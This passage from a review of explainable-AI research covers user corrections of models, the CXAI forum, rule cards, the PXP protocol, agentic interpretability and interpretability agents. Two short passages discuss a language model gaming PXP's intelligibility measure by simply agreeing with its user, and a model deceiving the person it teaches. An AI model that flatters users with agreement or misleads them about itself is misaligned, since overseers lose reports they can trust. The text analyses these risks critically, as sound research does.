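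The advantage in accuracy is less general. The researchers planted similar blind spots in 15 real datasets, and explanatory guided learning had the best or joint best F1 score on seven. On a banknote dataset it scored 0.77, while a method in which software picks the examples scored 0.85. The supervisors were all computer programs that could compare the rules with the true labels, so no person had to read a rule and decide whether it was true. The standard program chose the worst rule about 90% of the time, but a version that did so only 50% to 80% of the time trained models that were almost as good.

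The method therefore depends on rules that describe the model accurately and a supervisor who knows the subject well enough to spot a bad rule and think of a counterexample. In the experiments, the rules usually agreed with the model at an F1 score above 0.8, which leaves room for errors that no rule reveals. Reading rules takes more effort than answering questions about single cases, so Popordanoska and colleagues recommend the method where overestimating a model would have serious consequences. They suggest letting software ask the questions most of the time and showing the rules at intervals, on request, or when new answers have stopped changing the model.

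### Wrong corrections

Teso and Kersting's simulated users always gave complete and accurate corrections, but the EQUAS aircraft project found that real people do not. Experts can also be unsure. For example, a leaf in early infection may look healthy even to a plant biologist. Schramowski and colleagues say the effects of wrong feedback still need study. The available methods allow for some error. Ross and colleagues penalise a marked feature instead of deleting it, so a model can still use the feature if the data strongly support it. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to copies from doubtful corrections.

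A correction can also be too crude to express what the person knows. Ross and colleagues cite a model for pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of returning to hospital. Patients with asthma are at greater risk, but they had received better care, which improved their results in the records. A doctor would see at once that the explanation was wrong, but if she marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would learn to ignore it. She needs a way to specify that asthma raises the risk, which Ross and colleagues leave to future work.

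Some models cannot follow a correction even when it is right. Teso and Kersting used small coloured images that fitted two rules equally well, one about the corners and one about the top row. They then gave corrections that favoured one rule. A classifier designed to rely on few features moved towards that rule. A classifier of a type that tends to spread its weight over many features hardly changed, because it could satisfy the corrections and still use both rules.

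Domain experts may find it easier to edit rules directly. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) reviews several systems that allow this. In one, an expert can change an age limit in a rule or delete a condition about gender. The software stores the edit and applies it to the model's predictions without retraining. This works as a temporary fix, but results get worse as the edits move further from what the model learned. Another system generates artificial examples that follow the edited rules and retrains the model on them, which allows larger changes. When experts disagree, their rules can conflict, and somebody has to decide between them.

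The review also describes FIND, a tool for models that classify text. It shows a word cloud for each feature the model has learned, and a person can switch off any that are irrelevant to the task. If a spam filter has a feature that responds mainly to words like "love", the user can disable it for all messages at once.

### How much work corrections take

The amount of work varies greatly with the kind of error. The biologist in the sugar beet study made a single decision that covered every image, because the leaf was easy to separate from its background. If each image had contained a different misleading object, someone would have had to mark those objects one at a time. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that annotating explanations can be slow and that nobody knows how many rounds a model will need.

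A few good corrections can greatly reduce the labelling a model needs. In an experiment with coloured images like those above, Ross and colleagues trained a network to ignore everything except the corners. It reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, whereas without this guidance it needed almost 10,000. To switch a network from the corner rule to the other rule, they had to annotate about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough.

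They also propose a method that needs no annotation. Software trains a model, marks the features it relied on most as irrelevant, and then trains a second model that has to rely on different ones. It repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then picks the model whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits with grey patches, the second model had already recovered the ordinary accuracy without anyone pointing out the patches. The expert still has to examine every candidate, because some later models used the patches again.

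## Can users explain a model to one another?

The plant biologist who corrected the sugar beet network worked with developers who could retrain it. Most users cannot change the model, but they notice when it fails and what seems to help. Collaborative Explainable AI (CXAI) is a question-and-answer website where they can record these observations for one another. Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) introduced it in a paper of the same name and compared it to the Stack Exchange group of websites. DARPA funded the work, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

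The idea rests on self-explanation, in which people make sense of a system by piecing together what they have seen of it. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, cite evidence that users typically did not use interpretability tools as the designers intended, and conclude that people need to work out explanations for themselves. If they don't share those explanations, the next user has to work them out again.

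### From an observation to an answer

The researchers tried CXAI on an image classifier, a model that names the object in a photograph. Their pictures showed various tools in ten conditions, such as inside a leafy frame or converted to a sketch. A separate website, the AI Database Browser, displayed each picture with the classifier's labels, its confidence in each label, and whether the label was right. The master's thesis *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems* (Mamun, 2021) describes how participants browsed these results and posted what they noticed on CXAI.

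One entry concerns pictures with a blue frame. It could pass from one user to another as follows:

1. A user compares the framed pictures with the originals. The classifier gets some framed pictures wrong, but usually only when it also got the original wrong.
2. The user posts this observation under one of the site's headings, in this case "Why didn't it do x?" The post can include keywords and references.
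3. Other users add comments that extend or refine it.
4. Later, somebody wants to know whether the classifier will recognise a different tool in a blue frame. They search for the frame, read the entry, and check how the classifier does on the tool without it.

The third step helps only if people read the comments. In an early trial, two users looked for answers in the posts and ignored the comments, so Mamun changed the search results to show relevant comments beside each post.

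### Explanations without an explanation algorithm

*Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) uses "non-algorithms" for methods, tools and interfaces that support explanation without computing it from the model. One example is CXAI, a website where people write the content. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights, and they don't have to choose an attribution method.

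Such entries can cover things that an attribution for one prediction leaves out. Another user noticed that the classifier tended to mistake tools for plants when the surrounding frame covered part of the tool or came very close to it. A heatmap of one misclassified hammer might highlight the leaves, but it would not show that the mistake recurs with other tools or that the frame's position matters. Users can also give practical advice under headings such as "How can it fool me?" and "Here's a trick I discovered."

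### Checking the entries

Before testing CXAI on users, the researchers assessed its entries against "goodness criteria", properties of an explanation that raters can judge without a user study. In *Assessing Collaborative Explanations of AI using Explanation Goodness Criteria*, Mamun, Baker and colleagues (2021) report that the entries were typically correct, informative and understandable, and described larger patterns than algorithmic explanations usually do.

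Mamun's thesis reports that the researchers divided the entries into 95 statements and that two raters independently judged those that suited each criterion. Kappa measures how much the raters agreed beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Criterion | Statements | Result | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: is it fact or opinion? | 77 | 61 fact, 9 opinion, 7 disputed | 0.67 |
| Correctness: does it fit the classifier's results? | 79 | 66 correct, 1 incorrect, 12 partly correct according to at least one rater | 0.76 |
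| Scope: how many pictures does it cover? | 79 | 64 covered many pictures of several tools, or several conditions | 0.57 |
| Form: which question does it answer? | 95 | Both raters chose "what" for 69 and "why" for 9 | 0.76 |

The correctness score is impressive for people who were new to the classifier, but the raters may have been lenient. To test for this, the researchers mixed in 18 statements that were true of a different classifier. Both raters rejected 11 of these and accepted one, and at least one rater judged the other six partly correct.

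The researchers measured clarity with a readability formula based on word and sentence length. The entries averaged a US sixth-grade reading level, while ten Stack Exchange texts about deep learning averaged between eighth and ninth grade. Short sentences can still be confusing when read together. In one entry, the writer calls the black-and-white and sketch versions similar, then notes that they get different responses, then calls them similar again.

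To see whether the entries had missed anything important, the researchers asked a second group to browse the same results and list its observations in a spreadsheet. The two lists matched except in one or two places. This suggests that different people notice the same obvious patterns, although both groups could have missed the same subtle one.

The main gap was in form. Users often chose a "why" heading and then described what happened. Individual raters classified statements filed under "Why didn't it do x?" as "what" 52 times and as "why" only four times.

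### Two experiments with students

Mamun's first experiment tested whether the entries helped people predict the classifier's behaviour. Sixty-nine undergraduates answered ten multiple-choice questions about how the classifier would perform on certain tools in certain conditions. Most questions used new pictures. One group could search CXAI, and the other could browse the raw results in the AI Database Browser. For each question, participants also reported whether they had used their assigned website or answered some other way, such as by guessing.

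| | Raw results | CXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all answers | 54% | 65% |
| Answers given without using the website | 5% | 14% |
| Correct, when they used the website | 55% | 73% |
| Correct, when they did not | 25% | 26% |

The fairest comparison is between 65% and 54%, a statistically significant difference. The 73% figure leaves out the questions on which participants gave up on CXAI, which may have been the ones where they couldn't find a relevant entry. The groups took about the same time, not counting the hours other people had already spent finding and writing down the patterns.

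The improvement of 11 percentage points is much larger than the one from the hand-written rules in the EQUAS project. But the answers to Mamun's questions were easier to look up, because the researchers had made sure both websites contained all of them. Mamun acknowledges that this was an ideal case and that the experiment could not show how people react when CXAI has no answer.

In the second experiment, 43 undergraduates imagined that a hardware store was using the two websites to explain its AI's decisions to customers. Each student saw explanations from CXAI for four questions and example pictures from the browser for four others, and rated each set from 1 to 7 for satisfaction, sufficiency, completeness and trust. CXAI scored higher on all four, by between 0.32 and 0.40 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The students saw everything that a search of CXAI returned, or the three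 browser examples that researchers chose as the best, and did no searching themselves.

Higher ratings don't show that the students understood more. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues warn that extra explanatory material can make a system seem more trustworthy without helping anyone understand it. Mamun measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate experiments, so the results can't show whether the students who trusted the entries most also predicted the classifier best.

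*Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System* (Mamun, Alam and colleagues, 2022) concludes that CXAI may offer support that the dominant XAI approaches do not. The experiments provide little evidence for that comparison because neither included a heatmap, SHAP chart or other computed explanation. Mamun replies in a thesis that visual examples, which the browser supplied, are the backbone of many XAI systems. That is a reasonable defence of the second experiment, where researchers selected the examples, but less so of the first, where participants had to find useful examples themselves.

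Both experiments also had students use entries that other people had finished, so neither tested collaboration. Nobody compared these entries with entries by a single expert. The results support giving people written descriptions of a model's general behaviour, but they don't show that a community writes better ones than a single expert.

### Turning observations into lessons

A searchable website helps people who know what to look for, while a Cognitive Tutorial, another non-algorithmic method, teaches users the patterns before they need them. Linja's doctoral dissertation, *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023), develops a version based on "rule cards". Each card states a rule in words, shows examples of when it does and doesn't apply, and indicates how reliable the rule is. Learners then practise predicting what the system will do and receive immediate feedback.

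One card is about a model that reads handwritten digits. If someone draws a zero without closing the loop, the model often reads it as a six. In Linja's data, the model read 78 of 100 open zeros as sixes and read 60 of 100 closed zeros correctly.

In one study, 45 students predicted the model's answers correctly 73% of the time with no training, 81% after seeing examples of its successes and mistakes, and 92% after rule cards and practice. In the next study, accuracy was 85% with the cards alone, 88% with practice alone, and 91% with both.

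These scores partly reflect how Linja chose the test digits. Linja had removed digits to which more than one rule could apply, so each remaining digit fitted exactly one. In an earlier study without this selection, students scored 65% with no training, 69% with examples and 73% with rule cards and practice. Rules still helped, but their advantage over examples was four percentage points instead of 11.

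The researchers wrote the digit rules themselves. For a later study, Linja used drivers' social media posts about Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision. The posts dated from the first weeks after the system's wider release in October 2021. Researchers had already divided them into 273 statements and sorted these by theme. The most common complaint was unexpected use of lanes.

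From these posts, Linja wrote a rule that the car will probably drive in the middle of a residential road without lane markings. The card gives a possible reason, which is that the system treats the kerbs as the edges of its lane. Linja could not measure how often this happens, so the card shows a yellow traffic light for medium likelihood. In the practice session, a video of the car pauses as another vehicle approaches, and the learner predicts what will happen next. Participants predicted the car's actions more accurately after this training than without it.

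Mamun and Mueller obtained a similar result in two laboratory experiments with simulated driving scenarios, reported in *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla* (2023). People who had trained on information from drivers' forums were better at anticipating and recognising dangerous conditions. They consider forums valuable because manufacturers have an interest in hiding their systems' limitations. For *Exploring Learning Paths* (2024), Mamun and Mueller interviewed users of a new AI system whose vendor had given them minimal training, and found that these users drew on many sources.

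### Guesses, errors and outdated entries

Users can describe a model's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about its cause. The person who noticed tools being mistaken for plants wondered whether the classifier could separate the frame from the object. More browsing could show when the mistake occurs, but not what happens inside the network. The explanation about kerbs is a guess of the same kind. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues say that non-algorithmic methods can complement computed explanations as well as replace them. In this case, users could find the pattern and a specialist could then test its cause.

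A group may also agree on something false. Mamun replies that people can learn from errors if they recognise them. With the image classifier, anyone could check an entry against the stored results. Drivers have no such record, and several people might confirm a claim about a rare situation before anyone tests it properly. Comments can correct a false entry if later readers see them.

A new site has few entries, and people have little reason to visit until it has more. CXAI uses "bounties", as other question-and-answer sites do, which let users offer points for an answer. Mamun's experiments did not test whether bounties would attract contributors, because the researchers had recruited people to fill the site. Linja estimates that a newcomer to a system can develop the content for a set of rule cards within six weeks of using it.

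By then, the developer may have updated the model. Mamun sees this as a situation where CXAI has an advantage, because algorithmic explanations can depend on a model's architecture, whereas users can describe any new version without waiting for a new tool. But their old entries still describe the previous version. Software can rerun SHAP on a retrained model immediately, while someone has to recheck each entry about blue frames or unmarked roads. An outdated warning might only waste a driver's attention, but an outdated workaround could be dangerous.

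### Clinicians, patients and caregivers

Mamun's thesis proposed radiologists as a possible next group of users. In *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), Mamun, Novak and Salwei extended CXAI and Cognitive Tutorials to clinicians, patients and caregivers. They argue that showing how an algorithm works may help developers but often doesn't help people in real clinical situations. They cite qualitative studies in which patients preferred conversational explanations and caregivers struggled with unclear or incomplete AI outputs.

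The paper uses SEIPS, a framework for studying healthcare as a system of people, tasks and tools, to plan where each kind of explanation belongs in a patient's care. It contains two short vignettes and a design guide but no trial. Healthcare would be a harder test than the image classifier because a patient who reads that a model often misses a certain condition usually has no stored results to check the claim against.

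## How can each side keep track of what the other understands?

An explainer in a conversation can notice confusion and respond to it, whereas a forum entry is the same for every reader and its writer rarely finds out who misunderstood it. Researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld universities study how people notice and respond to confusion, and try to reproduce this in software. The more formal PXP protocol labels every message with whether its sender agrees with the previous one. Kim and colleagues, who proposed agentic interpretability, want a language model to build up a picture of its user and teach accordingly.

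### Monitoring and scaffolding

In *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) reject the assumption that a system can work out in advance what its user needs to know. People often discover what they don't understand only while someone is explaining, so the subject of the explanation shifts as they talk. The paper calls this joint process co-construction and divides it into monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means looking for signs of what the other person has understood, such as questions, nods and puzzled looks. Scaffolding, a term from research on how adults teach children, means giving the listener enough help to manage the next step and withdrawing that help as the listener improves.

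The paper also sketches this formally. Let C(t) be what the listener understands at time t. The explainer can't observe C(t) directly and has to infer an estimate, M(C(t)), from the listener's signals. The explainer also has a goal, G(t), for what the listener should understand. The next move depends on the gap between them:

Δ( G(t), M(C(t)) )

Suppose a system is telling a doctor how BMI affects a patient's diabetes score, and the doctor replies, "So losing weight would protect her?" The reply suggests that the doctor has mistaken a statement about the model for medical advice. The system should lower its estimate of the doctor's understanding and change its goal to explaining the difference between the patient's score and the patient's health.

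Rohlfing and colleagues do not say how a machine would calculate the gap. As evidence that monitoring matters, they cite an experiment in which pairs of people who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. They add that researchers had yet to confirm such findings for explanations.

TRR 318, a research centre that the two universities opened in July 2021, tested these ideas. According to its brochure, *Constructing Explainability* (2025), the centre ran 20 projects in fields from linguistics to computer science. Its researchers recorded people explaining things to one another. In an interview, *Developing explanations together* (Nienhaus, 2025), Rohlfing says that most explanations began as a monologue, but the listeners usually later asked questions or showed how well they were following.

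### A program with a model of its listener

The centre's most detailed system explains the board game Quarto. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes how the system chooses each statement. The system stores the rules as a network of facts and estimates how well the listener understands each one. A positive response raises the estimate for the latest fact, and a negative response or a confused question lowers it.

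The program also estimates the listener's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to speak up. It updates these estimates with Bayes' rule, which combines each new observation with the previous estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener has a 50% chance of being an experienced player. Experienced players say something like "mm-hm" after 60% of statements, and newcomers after 30%. One "mm-hm" raises the estimate to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. The link between expertise and positive feedback comes from an earlier study with people, which found no such link for negative feedback.

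After each update, the program searches through possible sequences of moves for the one that best helps the listener understand. If the listener seems distracted, repeating a fact may be enough. An attentive listener who is still confused is more likely to need different wording or a comparison.

Robrecht and colleagues first tested the program on five simulated listeners, and it developed a distinct strategy for each. This shows that the program adapts, but simulated listeners can't show whether adapting helps people. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports an online study with people that compared the program with one that did not adapt and one that tracked only the listener's knowledge. The study found that adapted explanations led to better understanding.

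### Asking a language model to do the same

A language model might be able to monitor and scaffold without a hand-built model of its listener. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) tested this with 277 people, who had up to 15 minutes to learn about Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle from Llama 3.1. One version of the model was instructed only to explain. The other was given definitions of monitoring and scaffolding and told to use both. Participants then answered questions about the facts and how to apply them.

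| | Basic instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| How co-constructive the model seemed (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answers about facts | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers about applying them | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. With the longer instructions, the model asked more questions and gave shorter replies, and people wrote more messages, but on average they didn't learn more.

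The model was better at asking whether people understood than at responding when they didn't. In the 14 conversations where a participant signalled confusion and the researchers could compare the text before and after, a standard measure of reading difficulty fell by 15.0% for sleep and 13.8% for black holes, but rose by 37.8% for Quarto. With the longer instructions, more people scored very high or very low. Participants who did more of the explaining tended to score higher, though they may have understood more to begin with. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so newer ones may scaffold better. In a text chat, however, no model could see the nods and frowns that people rely on.

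Other experiments concern what an explainer should say. For *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained student assistants explained the board game Quarto to 104 people. Some explanations focused on the pieces and rules, some on strategy, and some connected the two. People who heard the connected version were better at applying what they had learned, but no better at recalling how the game works. The effect was small and accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in scores. *SHIFT* (2025) cites evidence that telling people what not to do led to better performance than positive instructions alone. It also cites evidence that a robot tutor's deliberate hesitations regained people's attention and improved their memory of the material.

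These results favour adapting to the listener, but not consistently. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) also notes earlier research in which adaptive explanations did not reliably beat fixed ones. Much of the centre's evidence comes from a board game whose rules the explainer knows perfectly, whereas a system that explains a neural network may be wrong about it. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, the centre's second phase (January 2026 to June 2029) will study how people and systems establish a shared context.

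### Michie's three kinds of machine learning

PXP grew out of the work of Donald Michie, an early AI researcher who worried about machines that perform well but can't explain themselves. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) retells one of his stories. In 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook by looking up its moves in a table of every possible position. Thompson invited International Masters to take the queen's side and demonstrate the win, but they failed repeatedly against moves that seemed bizarre. They wanted to know the program's strategy, but the only answer available was "It's in the table."

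In 1988, Michie divided machine learning into three categories:

- **Weak** learning improves a system's performance as it receives data.
- **Strong** learning also requires the system to communicate what it has learned in a form people can understand.
- **Ultra-strong** learning also requires it to teach people, so that their own performance improves.

All the communication in this scheme goes from machine to person. Srinvasan and colleagues argue that a machine must also be able to use what people know. In their example, a machine can only guess how to sort points on a blank page into two groups. Once a geographer supplies a map, the machine can work out that one group consists of port cities, and its accuracy rises to 100%.

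### How PXP tags a message

In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) turned the idea of two-way communication into the PXP protocol. In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) then built a version that connects a human expert with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two sides take turns discussing one case. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The sender chooses the tag by comparing the message it just received with its own previous answer.

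| Does the other side's message agree with the sender's last answer? | Tag |
|---|---|
| Yes, on both prediction and explanation | RATIFY |
| On only one of them, and the sender now changes its answer | REVISE |
| On only one of them, and the sender keeps its answer | REFUTE |
| On neither | REJECT |

Mestha and colleagues allow REJECT only after a minimum number of messages. Until then, a sender who disagrees on both points uses REVISE if its answer has changed and REFUTE if it hasn't. The opening message has its own tag, INIT, which doesn't count towards the definitions below.

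- A session is **one-way intelligible** for one side if that side sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT.
- It is **two-way intelligible** if this holds for both sides.
- It shows **strong intelligibility** for one side if every tag that side sends is RATIFY or REVISE.
- It shows **ultra-strong intelligibility** for one side if it is strong for that side and at least one of the tags is REVISE.

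The last definition adapts Michie's idea of teaching. If a person sends REVISE, something in the machine's message has apparently changed their mind.

### An X-ray session, tag by tag

Suppose a chest X-ray shows pneumonia in the left lung. A session under these rules could go as follows:

1. The language model opens with a diagnosis of pneumonia and explains that it sees a cloudy patch in the right lung. The tag is INIT.
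2. The human side also has pneumonia as its diagnosis, but its report places the patch in the left lung. The diagnoses match and the explanations don't, so the tag is REFUTE. REVISE is not an option, because the human side has no earlier answer to change.
3. The language model keeps its diagnosis and moves the patch to the left lung. Its answer has changed, so the tag is REVISE.
4. The human side now finds that both the diagnosis and the explanation agree with its own. The tag is RATIFY.
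5. The language model finds the same and also sends RATIFY, which ends the session.

The human side sent REFUTE and RATIFY, and the language model sent REVISE and RATIFY, so the session is two-way intelligible. It is also ultra-strongly intelligible for the language model, which corrected its explanation, but not even strongly intelligible for the human side, because that side sent REFUTE in the second step.

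### Radiology and drug synthesis

Mestha and colleagues tried the protocol on two tasks. In one, the language model diagnosed up to five conditions from chest X-rays. In the other, it proposed a way to synthesise a small molecule and explained its plan. Every run had 20 sessions of up to ten messages each. The X-ray figures are medians of five runs, and the others come from single runs. The last two columns show sessions with two chemists, the first of whom had less training in chemistry but more in computing.

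| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays | Drug synthesis, controlled run | First chemist | Second chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the language model | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Between 85% and 95% of sessions were two-way intelligible, and in many of them the language model changed its answer in response to the human side. In the controlled runs, the model could revise its answer only if doing so improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its performance rose as sessions grew longer.

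The X-ray sessions used a database of expert diagnoses and reports in place of a radiologist, and a second language model judged whether each report agreed with the first model's explanation. The database could not change its answers, so the result for X-rays had to be zero.

The two chemists chose their own tags and could have sent REVISE, so their zeros are more informative. But the definition excludes some of the most important sessions. A chemist who objects to a plan, hears the reason for it and changes their mind would send REFUTE and then REVISE, and the REFUTE rules out both strong and ultra-strong intelligibility. Counting the chemists' REVISE tags would be a better test of whether they ever learned anything from the language model. In every session that was strong for the human side, both sides agreed immediately.

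### Does agreement show understanding?

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, describes PXP as a way to measure mutual understanding. PXP's tags are better evidence of agreement than of understanding.

Baskar and colleagues recognise part of this problem. When someone refutes a mathematical proof, the tag doesn't show whether they found a mistake or failed to follow the argument, so the researchers don't count a session in which one side only ever refutes. But this rule excludes some people who clearly did understand. In one case study, a radiologist reviewed a system's explanations for 30 X-rays of possible Covid patients. By their reckoning, the radiologist ratified 17, refuted 11 and rejected two, so only the 17 count as intelligible. Yet the radiologist had explained what was wrong with the 11. In one case, the radiologist pointed out that the system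 had overlooked a cloudy area in the upper right lung, which required understanding what the explanation covered.

RATIFY and REVISE can mislead in the other direction. Baskar and colleagues describe a "compliant machine" that revises its answer to match the human's, and the session counts as two-way intelligible. A language model that tends to agree with its users could meet this standard without learning anything. Mestha and colleagues found a related problem in the sessions with the two chemists, which had no accuracy check. The language model could count as understanding a chemist's correction because it accepted it, even if its performance did not improve.

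The protocol is still useful as a record of which message led which side to change its answer. Readers of ordinary chat logs have to work this out for themselves. To show that a chemist had understood a synthesis plan, researchers would also have to see what the chemist did with a new molecule.

### A language model that teaches

Agentic interpretability, the proposal by Kim and colleagues, is closer to Michie's ultra-strong learning because its purpose is to teach people about the model. It has three components:

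- **Proactive assistance.** The model doesn't only answer questions. It also offers clarifications and suggests what to explore next.
- **Multi-turn interaction.** The user's understanding develops over an extended conversation.
- **Mutual mental models.** The language model's picture of the user helps the user, in turn, to form a mental model of the language model.

The machine's picture of the user can be implicit, as when a chatbot remembers that someone has never heard of gravitational waves, or explicit, such as an organised map of what the user has understood, similar to the one in the Quarto program. An explicit map has the advantage that people can inspect and correct it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

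One approach borrows a principle from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. A model that could identify the limit of a user's ability could choose such tasks. The model might also need new vocabulary, because its standard for a "good" answer may differ from a person's. In related work, researchers add a word to a model's vocabulary to stand for the machine's version of a concept, so that people can discuss that concept with the model.

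The most unusual suggestion is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would switch off connections inside a model or amplify some of its activity while talking to it, and ask it to explain what had changed. Kim and colleagues compare this to surgeons who talk to patients during brain operations to find out what each region does. The researchers would know what they had altered and could compare the model's account with its measured behaviour.

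### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

The experiment closest to this kind of teaching used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept the ones that seemed new to human chess and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

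Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions based on the same ideas, and all four did better. The sample was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Even so, the grandmasters had more to learn from than the masters who faced Thompson's table, because the researchers had selected and grouped examples that could teach an idea.

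The teaching was not interactive. AlphaZero could not answer questions, find out why a player had chosen a different move, or pick the next position to suit that player. The researchers had used another neural network to decide which ideas were teachable, so the selection didn't depend on what each grandmaster already knew. Kim and colleagues imagine using a language model to make the teaching interactive. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, the model would design puzzles for that weakness and discuss the answers. The study shows that experts may be able to learn from a machine's internal concepts, but it did not test whether conversation would help them learn more.

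### Three objections

A model might deceive the person it is supposed to teach. Kim and colleagues reply that, as of 2025, most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so researchers should develop these methods while models still cooperate. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect a model's internals without relying on its cooperation. They also think long conversations would make deception harder to sustain, especially during open-model surgery, when researchers can check the model's claims against what they observe inside it. This is plausible but untested, and a contradiction could just as easily come from a mistake as from deception.

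Models are likely to make unintentional mistakes when explaining themselves, because they often can't identify why they behave as they do. For example, a model may handle long documents badly without reporting it. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. They suggest that the person and the model investigate together. The person proposes a hypothetical input, the model responds, and both revise their account of the model's behaviour. This works best if someone runs the new input, because the model's prediction of what it would do may be as unreliable as its original explanation.

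The last objection is that a conversation, unlike a heatmap or a list of rules, leaves no shared record for people to criticise. Kim and colleagues rely on the model's closing summary to provide one. They plan to judge the teaching by its results, such as whether people can predict the model's behaviour. But if the model describes its own behaviour incorrectly, its summary will repeat the mistake, and readers will need evidence from outside the conversation to find it.

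## How do researchers and AI agents divide the work of explaining a model's internals?

A language model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, so researchers also look for evidence inside the network. Specialists used to do most of this work by hand. Interpretability agents, which are language models with tools for experimenting on other models, now do a growing share of it. People still choose most of the questions and judge whether the evidence supports the answers.

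### The steps and who does them

*MechRL* (2026) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it and decide how to measure it. They then decide what counts as a component and map the connections between components. Finally, they remove the connections the behaviour doesn't depend on until only a small circuit remains. Somebody still has to work out what each component in the circuit does, test that explanation and write it up.

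| Step | Around 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour to explain | People | Mostly people, though some agents pick features to study |
| Locate the components | Software searches a network that people have mapped | Software or a trained agent searches |
| Propose what each component does | People for circuits, language models for single neurons and features | Agents can do this for circuits too |
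| Test the proposal by intervention | People for circuits, an agent called MAIA for parts of image models | Agents write and run tests, and people check them |
| Write the account | People for circuits | Agents write drafts, and people review them |

Software took over the search first because searching involves testing tens of thousands of connections against a fixed measure. MechRL trains an agent for this step alone and leaves the interpretation to others. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) automates a different, larger part of the work. It picks features to study without being given a list, then repeatedly refines its explanations of them.

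### Testing a component with two prompts

The standard test is activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to study how language models count letters. With an invented pair of prompts, the test works as follows:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt that asks how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and save its internal activity. The answer is 2.
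2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt that asks the same about "belly". The answer is 0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activity at one place in the network with the saved activity from "berry".
4. Measure how far the model's output moves back towards 2.

The share of the answer that the patch restores is

(Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

where Δ measures how strongly the model favours the clean prompt's answer. If Δ is 4 for "berry", −2 for "belly" and 2.5 after the patch, the patch has restored 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75%.

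Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from "belly" into "berry". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the first direction shows what restores a behaviour and the second shows what breaks it. The results can differ, for example when two components carry the same information. Patching in either one may restore the answer, but disrupting only one may change nothing because the other still works.

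A successful patch shows that a part of the network matters for the answer, but researchers need further hypotheses and more specific tests to find out whether that part detects the letter, counts it or passes on the total.

### MAIA designs its own experiments

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, was an early system that could itself propose an explanation, design an experiment to test it and revise the explanation based on the result. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented it as a way to answer users' questions about trained models. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, the researcher Tamar Rott Shaham contrasts MAIA with earlier tools that labelled data in a single pass.

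Suppose a neuron in an image model responds most strongly to photographs of dogs in snow. An agent like MAIA can generate pictures of dogs indoors and of snow without dogs and measure the neuron's response to each. If only the snow affects the response, the agent removes dogs from its description.

MAIA's descriptions of neurons were comparable to those of human experts, but it mainly described individual parts of a network and did not explain how the parts of a circuit work together. It was also expensive, costing $65 to $116 per 100 neurons when *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with a newer language model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, that can reuse results from earlier experiments, whereas MAIA had to fit all its code into one function.

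### HyVE explains a circuit

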